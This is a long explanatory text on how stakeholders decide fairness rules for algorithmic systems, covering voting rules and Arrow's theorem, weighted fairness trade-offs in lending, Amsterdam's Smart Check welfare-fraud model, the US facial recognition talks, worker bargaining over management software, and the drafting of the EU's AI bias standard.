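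### Counting the EARN rankings

Luo and colleagues scored the 18 individual rankings from *EARN Fairness* with a shortened form of the Borda count, giving 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third.

| Metric | First choices | Second choices | Third choices | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| Consistency | 5 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 1 | 1 | 21 |

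Counterfactual fairness comes third, although it had more first choices than consistency and all three teams adopted it. Only one team adopted consistency.

The order of the lower two depends on how many points each rank earns. If a first choice earned 3 points, a second 1 and a third nothing, counterfactual fairness would beat consistency by 19 to 18. The original scoring favours consistency because ten people listed it in their top three, while only eight listed counterfactual fairness.

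The metrics also compete with each other in the count, whereas the teams combined a group metric with an individual one. Through discussion, the teams found reasons to choose counterfactual fairness as the individual metric. A member of Team 1 pointed out that using consistency would mean explaining what a "neighbor" was, while anybody could understand changing "male" to "female". People who rank metrics without discussion don't hear such arguments.

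Team 3 departed furthest from its members' rankings. The five people who attended had given conditional statistical parity 10 points, consistency 7 and counterfactual fairness 6, yet after their debate they put counterfactual fairness first. One person who supported it in the debate had originally ranked consistency first and hadn't listed counterfactual fairness at all. That person may have heard a better argument or given way to a forceful speaker. Counting points gives a quiet person's ranking as much weight as a confident person's, so the teams' choices were not necessarily better than the rankings the points produced.

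Luo and colleagues suggest scoring as a fallback for groups that cannot agree. They are wary of relying on it because they see it as a technical solution to a partly social problem.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting can also fail to produce a clear winner. Suppose the parties to the loan talks rank three options: keeping the tool as it is, having loan officers review flagged applications, and dropping the tool. The debt adviser's first choice is to drop the tool. Her second is to keep it as it is, because she does not want a review to let more people borrow.

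| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Keep | Review | Drop |
| Applicants' group | Review | Drop | Keep |
| Debt adviser | Drop | Keep | Review |

By two votes to one, the parties prefer keeping the tool to reviewing it, reviewing it to dropping it, and dropping it to keeping it. Each party has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

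In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) explains that the theorem applies when there are at least three options. No rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can then meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any rankings people might have and always gives a consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
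- The group's order for two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the third condition. Suppose three people rank the options keep, review, drop, and two rank them review, drop, keep. Review wins with 7 points, ahead of keep with 6 and drop with 2. If somebody removes "drop" from the ballot, keep beats review by 3 points to 2, even though nobody has changed how they rank those two. A bank that wanted to keep its tool could therefore win the vote by ruling out the option to drop it.

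Arrow's theorem is about combining fixed rankings. It does not stop people from changing their rankings after a discussion, thinking of a new option or all accepting their second choice. Its conditions also do not define fairness, and *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) deliberately avoids calling two of them fairness axioms. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents, interprets the theorem as showing that mathematics prevents a universally fair consensus, but this overstates the result, at least for human stakeholders.

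In practice, a group has to decide which condition it can best do without. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) similarly recommends asking which properties a rule preserves instead of looking for one best rule. A rule can also come close to meeting a condition. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* measured how close rules come on data from Scottish local elections, and the Borda count scored well for both stability and agreement with majorities.

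*Beyond Arrow* describes another solution, which is to vote on questions where people's rankings follow only certain patterns. A fairness threshold may be such a question. If each person likes a limit less the further it is from their own preferred number, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and no alternative can win a majority against the median of those numbers. Nine of the 18 EARN participants chose a group threshold of 8 points or less, and the other nine chose 10 or more, so no alternative would win a majority against any limit from 8 to 10 points.

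The middle number is also harder to manipulate than the average, which was 9.3. If the participant who chose 30 had asked for 100, the average would have risen to 13.2, but the middle number would not have changed. A vote could therefore have supplied the number missing from the teams' agreements. But all 18 participants judged the model from an applicant's point of view, and including a few lenders might have changed the middle number.

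### Weighted totals

A ranking shows that the debt adviser prefers one option to another, but not how much she cares. Weighted optimisation uses scores, so it can take this into account. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, let stakeholders assign weights to eight fairness metrics. Each metric is a ratio between two groups' results, and 1 means they are equal. A computer then trains the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

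prediction error − λ × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈)

Each R is a metric and each w is its weight. The number λ sets how much fairness counts against accuracy.

In one example, a model uses American survey data to predict who will make at least ten medical visits in a year. Healthcare providers want similar predictions for white and non-white patients who have similar health and turn out to need frequent care. Public health officials want the average prediction to be similar for both groups, regardless of who turns out to need care.

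| Weight on providers' metric | Weight on officials' metric | Providers' metric | Officials' metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.91 | not reported | 82.26% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.69% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.07% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.41% |
| 0% | 100% | not reported | 0.96 | 84.56% |

Equal weights do not produce equal sacrifices. At 50% each, the providers' metric is 0.10 below the best they could get alone, while the officials' metric is 0.03 below theirs. Both fall 0.04 short when the providers have 90% of the weight. Stakeholders would need to see the results before they could tell whether an even split of the weights was neutral.

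A weighted sum is only one way to combine scores. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) compares several "compromise functions", rules that choose an action based on how much each party would value it. In the paper's lending example, a bank, an applicant and a regulator each value three actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The values below are invented.

| Action | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Sum | Lowest value | Product |
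|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Smaller loan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Refusal | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The full loan has the highest total value across the parties. The smaller loan ranks first under maximin, which compares options by how the worst-off party does, and under Nash's rule, which multiplies the parties' gains, with all fallbacks set to zero here. In tests on real loan records, Vineis and colleagues found that strategies serving one party or one goal tended to do well on accuracy but worse on demographic parity, and that better predictions did not remove the difference.

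Adding up the values or comparing the lowest ones only makes sense if a value of 0.5 means the same for a bank as for an applicant. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) argues that any theory of compromise needs such comparisons between people, and that they are difficult without money. Money doesn't remove the difficulty, because losing £1,000 is a much heavier burden for most young borrowers than for a bank.

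### Who sets the weights and the options

Rahman and colleagues assigned the stakeholders' preferences based on their reading of earlier research. They also identified patient advocacy groups as a third stakeholder with its own metric, but left them out when balancing the weights. Vineis and colleagues likewise set the parties' values in advance. Their system chooses among the compromise functions by scoring each on measures such as profit and demographic parity, and the user decides how much each measure counts. If the user is the bank, it can set the terms of its own compromise with the other parties.

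The participants in *WeBuildAI* themselves chose how to divide the votes, although they gave 46% to the organisation already in charge. Most thought its staff knew the whole operation best. Loan applicants might be less willing to give a bank that share of the votes on its own loan tool.

Developers make these choices even when nobody discusses weights. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) shows that methods for making a model fairer to different groups can each be understood as a bargain between those groups. A developer who picks a method therefore sets the terms of that bargain, perhaps without realising it.

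Stakeholders could instead see the possible results before choosing among them. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) calculate the policies for which neither the lender's profit nor fairness can improve without making the other worse. On German credit data, a policy that does the most for the worst-off group could leave the lender about 98% of its maximum profit, while making both groups equally well off would leave it less than 75%. A bank that expected fairness to be expensive might readily accept the first aim after seeing these figures.

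*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) similarly varies a single fairness weight from 0 to 1 to show lenders and applicants the available trade-offs, but someone still has to choose one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which plots such trade-offs for a bank, acknowledges that its framework has no principled way to make that choice.

A person may also object to every option on the curve. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. An applicant who thinks no machine should score people cannot express that view by moving a fairness weight from 0.4 to 0.6. The bank could add "drop the tool" to the ballot, but only if it was prepared to accept that result.

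### Compared with negotiation

Voting is much faster than negotiation once a system is running. The *WeBuildAI* software took about five seconds to produce recommendations for each donation, and no committee could meet about every one. But setting it up was slow, with many participants attending four or five sessions over a year. The EARN teams agreed on their metrics in about an hour, so negotiation may well be quicker for a single decision, such as a limit on one loan tool's error rates.

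Voting also works for far more people than discussion, which becomes unwieldy as a group grows. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) showed that organisers can efficiently estimate the result of a Borda count in a large crowd. A bank could ask thousands of applicants to rank its options instead of relying on one representative.

People may misreport their preferences under either method. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely in food donation, because each participant's model votes on many future decisions that the participant cannot predict. A bank voting once on its own tool knows what it wants and has a stronger reason to exaggerate.

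How well voting protects a minority depends on the rule. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) notes that some voting methods favour options with majority support, while the Borda count tends to give niche aims a better chance. In the five-person example, the Borda count chose the review over the option that three of the five ranked first. A maximin rule protects whoever would do worst, but a weighted sum can leave a party with little. When the healthcare providers had 10% of the weight, their metric fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In a negotiation that requires everyone's consent, a small group can refuse such a result, but this protects the group only if it can do without an agreement and feels free to object.

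The clearest advantage of negotiation is that it can produce new options. The food charity's models could rank recipients in thousands of ways, but they could not generate the option of looking for more donors in poorer areas. Computers can find unfamiliar policies within the range they search. Gupta and colleagues, for example, found that giving some applicants a chance of approval, rather than a fixed yes or no, could make outcomes more equal at the same cost to the lender. But a program that searches only for ways to approve or refuse loans will not find options such as free debt advice or a clause protecting loan officers who overrule the tool. The parties to the loan talks could negotiate over measures like these first, then vote on the size of the gap, the one number they still dispute.

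## What happens when a party refuses

A party's refusal stops an AI system only if its backers cannot go ahead without that party. A city can test a system even if its advisory council objects. A group that leaves voluntary talks keeps its name off the result, but the others can continue without it. A union with a right to bargain can withhold an agreement that the employer needs. These differences mattered when welfare recipients opposed a fraud-detection model in Amsterdam and when privacy groups quit American talks about facial recognition. They also underlie a current European dispute over software that manages workers.

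### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select social assistance applications for investigation. A flagged application was not automatically refused, but investigators could demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments could also arrive late during the investigation. More than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing.

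Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and describe its history in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. They also wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

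The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of welfare recipients and organisations representing them. The ordinance that set out its powers, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), allowed up to 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for recipients themselves. The Participation Council could give advice whether or not it was asked, and the city's executive had to weigh that advice explicitly but did not have to follow it.

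| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Officials present Smart Check to the Participation Council |
| March 2022 | The Participation Council advises the city to stop |
| Before the pilot | Developers remove age and other disputed variables |
| May 2022 | The first model shows bias against migrants and men |
| April to August 2023 | The city tries the model on real applications |
| Early November 2023 | Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommends ending the project |
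| Late November 2023 | Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stops it |
| 17 April 2024 | The city council agrees with his decision |

Many of these dates come from the city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), which contains a mistake. It says officials presented the final evaluation to a committee in "February of 2023", before the pilot began. They must have done so in February 2024, since the city carried out the evaluation at the end of 2023. Sources also disagree about when the pilot ran. It ran from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. By either account, the city began the pilot more than a year after the Participation Council had advised it to stop.

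The Participation Council objected that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also thought the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The developers answered part of the first objection by removing age. They could not answer the last one by making the model more accurate or spreading its errors more evenly, because Smart Check would still process the data of every 1,000 applicants to look for about 30 people.

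After six months the Participation Council stopped taking part. "We distrusted it from the start," one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the journalists. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but none of them represented the people Smart Check would investigate.

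### What the bias tests found

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
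|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On that measure, a non-Dutch applicant was 1.3 times as likely as a Dutch applicant to face a wrongful flag. On the third, the false-positive rate, the ratio was 1.7. On the fourth, the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

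These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the table and 60% of the others needed investigation, so Chouldechova's conflict between fairness tests applied here too. But investigators had decided which cases counted as needing investigation, and the city admitted that this involved subjective judgement. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have come from how the investigators judged cases.

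The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which changes how much the model learns from each record. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among those who had not needed investigation, they did the opposite. This weakened the model's association between suspicion and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants.

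| Who or what selected the applications | More wrongful flags, by nationality | More wrongful flags, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch applicants, by about 30%; non-Western applicants had almost twice the rate of Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | Men, with little change |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

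In the tests, reweighting achieved what the city had asked for. But it also widened the gap in the share of wrong flags, and the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. Full-time parents already fared worse under the model.

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The cut-off was probably too low. More than half of the training records had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the cut-off, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

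The city's account is more favorable to the model. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot may have covered too few applications to settle the question of bias. Suppose it had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That would be about 22% more women than men, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months of testing, so finding out whether the pilot's opponents were right would have required continuing the pilot they opposed.

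### Whether the advice made a difference

The city says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check, because the Participation Council identified potentially discriminatory variables and the developers removed them before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports emphasises that the city continued despite the council's objections, and writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that officials eventually ended the project "as political pressure mounted".

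Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The city accepted advice about how to build the model but rejected the advice not to use it, which was the Participation Council's main point. "Crucial" therefore describes the Council's influence on the list of variables much better than its influence on the decision whether to use the model.

The elected city council had little say at this stage either. Its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking them to decide.

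De Zwart, too, could only advise. He had once run the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and had been advising the city informally for nearly two years. He warned that equalising errors by nationality could still leave the model biased against, for example, migrant women, and that such bias would be hard to detect. In November 2023 he told the city that Smart Check risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Groot Wassink stopped the project that month.

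The Participation Council had raised similar concerns 20 months earlier. By November the city also had pilot results, and by its own condition it could continue only if it could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Groot Wassink later said he would have found a heavily biased pilot very difficult to justify, and other parties would have been right to criticise him for it. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city would probably have kept the model, and the objection about disproportionate use of data would have had no more influence than it did in 2022.

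The Participation Council no longer existed by the time of the final decision. On 24 January 2024 the city council repealed the ordinance that established it, explaining in the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. The repeal decision does not connect this with Smart Check.

A year later the city council created a smaller advisory body with the same basic power. Under the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time. The executive also appoints the members, and nobody who sat on the old Participation Council may join. The official reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who argued over Smart Check as a member of the old council.

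A veto would have spared applicants the pilot and saved some of the estimated €500,000 the city spent, along with €35,000 for Deloitte, but it would not have made welfare investigations fair. The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that her group had always said so.

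If the Participation Council had been able to bargain, it could have asked for something in return for its consent, such as that the city correct the caseworkers' bias first. De Zwart suggested another possibility, an algorithm to find people who are entitled to social assistance but do not apply for it. Officials who wanted to use data and recipients who distrusted investigations might both have supported that. As an adviser, the Participation Council could make such suggestions, but the city could start its pilot without accepting any of them.

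### Leaving the facial recognition talks

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, tried to get companies and privacy groups to work together on a code of conduct for facial recognition. The law firm Mintz (2015) explains that the code would be voluntary but enforceable, and would apply the White House's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights to the technology. The meeting records in NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* include proposals from both sides, among them an ethical framework from the American Civil Liberties Union and recommendations from the International Biometrics Industry Association.

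The talks began in February 2014. In June 2015, after about a dozen meetings, nine privacy and consumer advocates left, including every privacy advocate who had taken part from the beginning.

They left over consent. In a joint statement published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), they insisted that in many situations a company should identify people by their faces only if the people had chosen to allow it. They sought agreement on one basic case, in which an unfamiliar company tracks people walking down a public street and identifies them by name. The industry representatives would not accept a consent rule for that case, and could not agree on any other concrete case where a company should need permission.

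Alvaro Bedoya, one of the nine, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only if customers chose it, partly because of state laws. He complained that the trade associations had taken a less protective position than the companies they represented. An association may be reluctant to accept a rule that any member would dislike, even if most members already follow it. Separate talks with the leading companies might have produced a stronger code, though it would have bound fewer firms.

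The Consumer Federation of America attributed the failure to companies having no incentive to accept anything that might limit their business (Grant, 2015, *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*). The companies had a good fallback, since without a code they could carry on as before. The privacy groups could offer little that the companies needed except their approval.

The talks continued after they left. The agency scheduled the next meeting for 28 July, according to Identity Week's *NTIA presses on with commercial facial recognition talks*. In June 2016 the talks produced "best practice" recommendations. Several of the groups that had left criticised these in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016).

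By their account, the document merely encouraged companies to consider certain questions, such as whether people had enrolled voluntarily and whether face data might affect their access to jobs, credit or housing. It also encouraged companies to give people some control over the sharing of their data, but only sharing with unaffiliated firms that did not already have it. It did not encourage companies to ask for consent or to let people correct or delete their data. Even these recommendations did not apply to companies that used facial recognition to aim marketing at groups, such as young children.

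This description comes from the document's opponents, who had reason to stress what was missing. But it fits the talks, because the advocates quit over consent and the parties who stayed did not recommend it.

If the groups had stayed, they might have won smaller improvements, such as a right to delete face data. But in 16 months they had failed to get agreement on a single case where consent should be required, and the companies could have pointed to their presence as a sign of support. Bedoya said that without consumer groups, people could call the talks only an "industry" process. Sustained opposition from such an important interest would also rule out a consensus as technical standards bodies define it.

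By leaving, the groups prevented a false consensus, but they did not give people in public more control over how their faces were used. The groups cited the weak recommendations to argue for legislation, which would bind companies whether or not they agreed to it.

### Bargaining over software at work

Employers increasingly use algorithms to allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance and recommend discipline. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies in the European Union said they already used AI or algorithmic management. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite this figure to argue that workers should bargain collectively over such systems, including whether employers introduce them and how they are designed. They think workers have no real influence when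 employers tell them about a system shortly before installing it.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants software that changes shifts at a day's notice to match expected demand. In a consultation, workers could explain that parents cannot arrange childcare that quickly, and the chain could still install the software. If the chain needed the union's agreement, the union could accept the demand forecasts in exchange for a week's notice and a manager's review of disputed shifts. The union could also ask for regular figures on who gets the worst hours, and negotiate how large a gap between parents and other staff would be acceptable.

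European law gives workers a number of protections in late 2026, but they have large gaps:

| Law | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Human oversight, review of automated decisions, information and consultation | Covers only platform work, such as food delivery through an app |
| AI Act | Oversight and transparency for certain high-risk systems used in employment | Does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI |
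| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data and on certain automated decisions | A system can comply and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules |

Two of these laws are only starting to have an effect. Member states had until early December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and an amendment in July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Even where the protections apply, they mostly entitle workers to learn about a system, comment on it or have a decision reviewed. An employer can meet all these requirements and still go ahead over workers' objections.

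The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that might fill some of the gaps. At the end of November 2026, its executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the text in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then still have to agree on it. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to cover every sector and every kind of management software. Employers would have to assess the risks before introducing a system, offer independent human review and suspend systems that do harm. They would also remain responsible for software they buy.

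Under German law, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect, before introducing technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The works council therefore cannot block a system forever, but the employer cannot simply note its objections and proceed, as Amsterdam did with the advice it received.

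Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an experiment by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from new technology. This is encouraging for employers who fear that involving workers will make the technology less useful. However, it is evidence for consultation, which Aloisi and De Stefano argue is not enough.

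The German setting makes the result harder to interpret. Managers may listen more carefully during a consultation if they know that a works council could send the dispute to a committee. If so, the same consultation might achieve less in a country where workers lack that power. To find out, researchers would need to compare firms where workers can withhold agreement with similar firms, introducing similar software, where workers can only comment.

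### What the power to refuse changed

In Amsterdam, the Participation Council's advice changed the model's inputs, but the city still decided whether to test it. In the American talks, leaving changed what the remaining parties could claim about their recommendations but apparently didn't strengthen the recommendations themselves. The right to bargain changes an employer's position before the software arrives, because delay has a cost and workers can ask for something in return for ending it. Bargaining has the least evidence on results, since neither the European rules nor the OECD experiment shows what workers gained by refusing.

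The applicants' group in the loan talks could be in any of these positions. If the group could only advise, the bank might remove a disputed feature, such as an applicant's postcode, but keep the cut-off the group objected to. If the group walked out, the bank could no longer say that applicants supported the tool, but this would hardly matter unless the bank was worried about its reputation or its regulator. If the law required the group's agreement before the bank changed its scoring, the group could hold out for the human review of every flagged application.

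Such a right would also let the group block improvements. Suppose the bank proposed a new tool that halved wrongful refusals for every age group but left younger applicants with the higher rate. If the group refused until the rates were equal, the old tool would stay in use, and younger applicants would be wrongly refused twice as often as under the new one. A deadline followed by an independent decision, as in the German system, would limit that damage. The bank would still have a reason to negotiate, because the decision might go against it.

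## When an agreement is not a fair decision

A deal on the loan tool could be unfair even if the bank, the applicants' group and the debt adviser all signed it and each was free to refuse. It might burden people who weren't invited to negotiate, or reflect the bank's resources more than anyone's reasons. A member of the applicants' group might have kept quiet because everyone else seemed satisfied. The parties could also understand each other perfectly and still agree to something that wrongs somebody.

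### Absent parties

Signing an agreement gives people some reason to keep to it, which those who were never asked do not have. Leaving them out also makes agreement easier, because the parties can settle their differences at the absent people's expense.

The people whom AI systems assess are often missing from decisions about fairness. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, interviewed 11 practitioners who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, mostly ones that detect fraud or predict who will need social support. They found that citizens were "structurally absent" throughout the life of these systems, while developers made many of the decisions about fairness. One developer said that the municipality helped define the metrics, but that two people on the development team made the final choice. A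 programme manager relied on the technical team's judgement about error rates and bias.

The study shows who made the decisions, but because all 11 interviewees were practitioners, it doesn't show what benefit recipients would have changed. It also shows why officials hesitate to invite recipients. One product owner said that meetings with a citizens' council usually turned into conflict and that it was hard to get its members out of "anger mode". Another interviewee complained that a council had given "a general no to technology" instead of asking a targeted question.

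Stakeholders who reject a system outright have still answered the question of whether to build it. Amsterdam's Participation Council rejected Smart Check and had reasons for it. If officials treat a refusal as a misunderstanding, they will end up inviting only people who are likely to agree.

No organisation can invite everyone, and some systems affect people much more than others. One of the Dutch researchers thought a focus group of citizens would be useful for a system that used a lot of personal data, but less so for one that planned road repairs. This is a sensible rule of thumb, although a repair system can neglect poorer districts, and the residents would probably notice first. The harder problem is that the organisation running the talks usually chooses who takes part, and Curto and Comim cite research suggesting that companies favour their existing stakeholders.

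### Drafting the European standard on bias

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with bias, but it leaves much of the detail to technical standards, including a draft standard on bias called prEN 18283. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the Act's matching requirements. At most a few hundred people are drafting these rules, which could affect anyone in Europe who applies for a loan, a job or a benefit.

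Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standard through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people involved in the committee, mainly from what they had posted online. Of these, 78 (55%) represented companies or consultancies, 23 came from universities or think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

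The European Commission gave a different figure in February 2026, citing the committee's own survey, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. The two counts are fairly close, since the campaigners' figures put 45% of members outside industry. Outsiders can't check either count, because the membership list does not show who employs each expert. Neither count shows how many members have been refused a loan or flagged for fraud by an AI system, and an academic who studies credit scoring is no substitute for someone with that experience.

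The committee seeks consensus in stages, under the rules in CEN-CENELEC (2026) and the guidance in CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*:

| Stage | Who takes part | How they establish consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Individual experts, including some from unions and consumer groups | The convenor judges whether there is consensus, with the group's agreement |
| Technical committee | National delegations, with other organisations as observers | The chair seeks unanimity, then consensus, and can finally accept a majority if the minutes record sustained opposition |
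| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can comment, but only national bodies vote | The committee assesses the votes and comments |
| Formal vote | National bodies | In CEN, 55% of the votes cast, from countries with 65% of the voters' combined population |

CEN tells a national body to abstain if the interested parties in its country cannot reach a consensus, and abstentions do not count. Suppose ten countries of equal size take part. Four abstain because their stakeholders are divided, five vote yes and one votes no. The standard passes with 83% of the votes, although stakeholders in only half of the countries agreed to support it.

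CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the process for key AI standards through exceptional measures announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a draft that does well at the enquiry stage can be published without a formal vote. Small groups of already active experts would finish the drafting. If these measures apply to the bias standard, people who were not involved from the start will find it even harder to join later.

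The process has several safeguards. ETUC points out that any stakeholder in a member country can take part in the public enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC proposed additions to a working draft of the bias standard in the spring, before the enquiry. The EU also funds some of this work, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for work on standards of every kind. The Commission reviews each standard before it gains legal effect.

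The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, looked into whether this was enough. In a letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she called the lack of public agendas, minutes and membership details a significant issue, because the finished standards become part of EU law. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more transparent. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review was meaningful.

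These safeguards work best for organised groups, but even those groups face long timetables and high costs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) drew on experts who mostly saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. A delivery driver with an irregular income is unlikely to comment on a draft standard. Consensus in the committee is therefore better evidence that companies can apply the standard than that the people those companies assess would find it fair.

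### Participation without power

People can take part in a process and still have no influence on the result. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "participation-washing" for several related failures. An organisation may call something participation when it is not, carry out participation badly, or use participants' voices to support a decision it has already made.

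Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People work for AI systems, often without knowing it, when they label images to prove they are human or correct a faulty result. In a consultation, designers ask for people's views during a short project. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which people share knowledge and help to design the system. A bank would confuse these kinds of participation if it studied how applicants click through its website and then announced that thousands of customers had helped to design its loan tool.

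Some cities require participation workshops before they approve a building project. Sloane and colleagues warn that these workshops can become performances, after which the experts ignore what people recommended. Birhane and colleagues give a much older and harsher example from the 1920s, when British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on citizen participation, who called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" that lets those in charge say they considered all sides.

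A powerful party can also make support look broader than it is. A multinational with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body, so a chair who counts countries may be counting one company several times. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points, which looked like consensus even though they all had the same line manager. This is one person's account in a report critical of the industry, though a former employee of the consumer organisation BEUC described something similar.

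The Commission defends a large role for industry. Companies understand the technology and will have to apply the standards, and a strict ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every firm that provides AI systems. Weak participation can also do some good. For example, a bank that invited applicants only for publicity might learn that its form rejects payslips from delivery apps, and fix the form.

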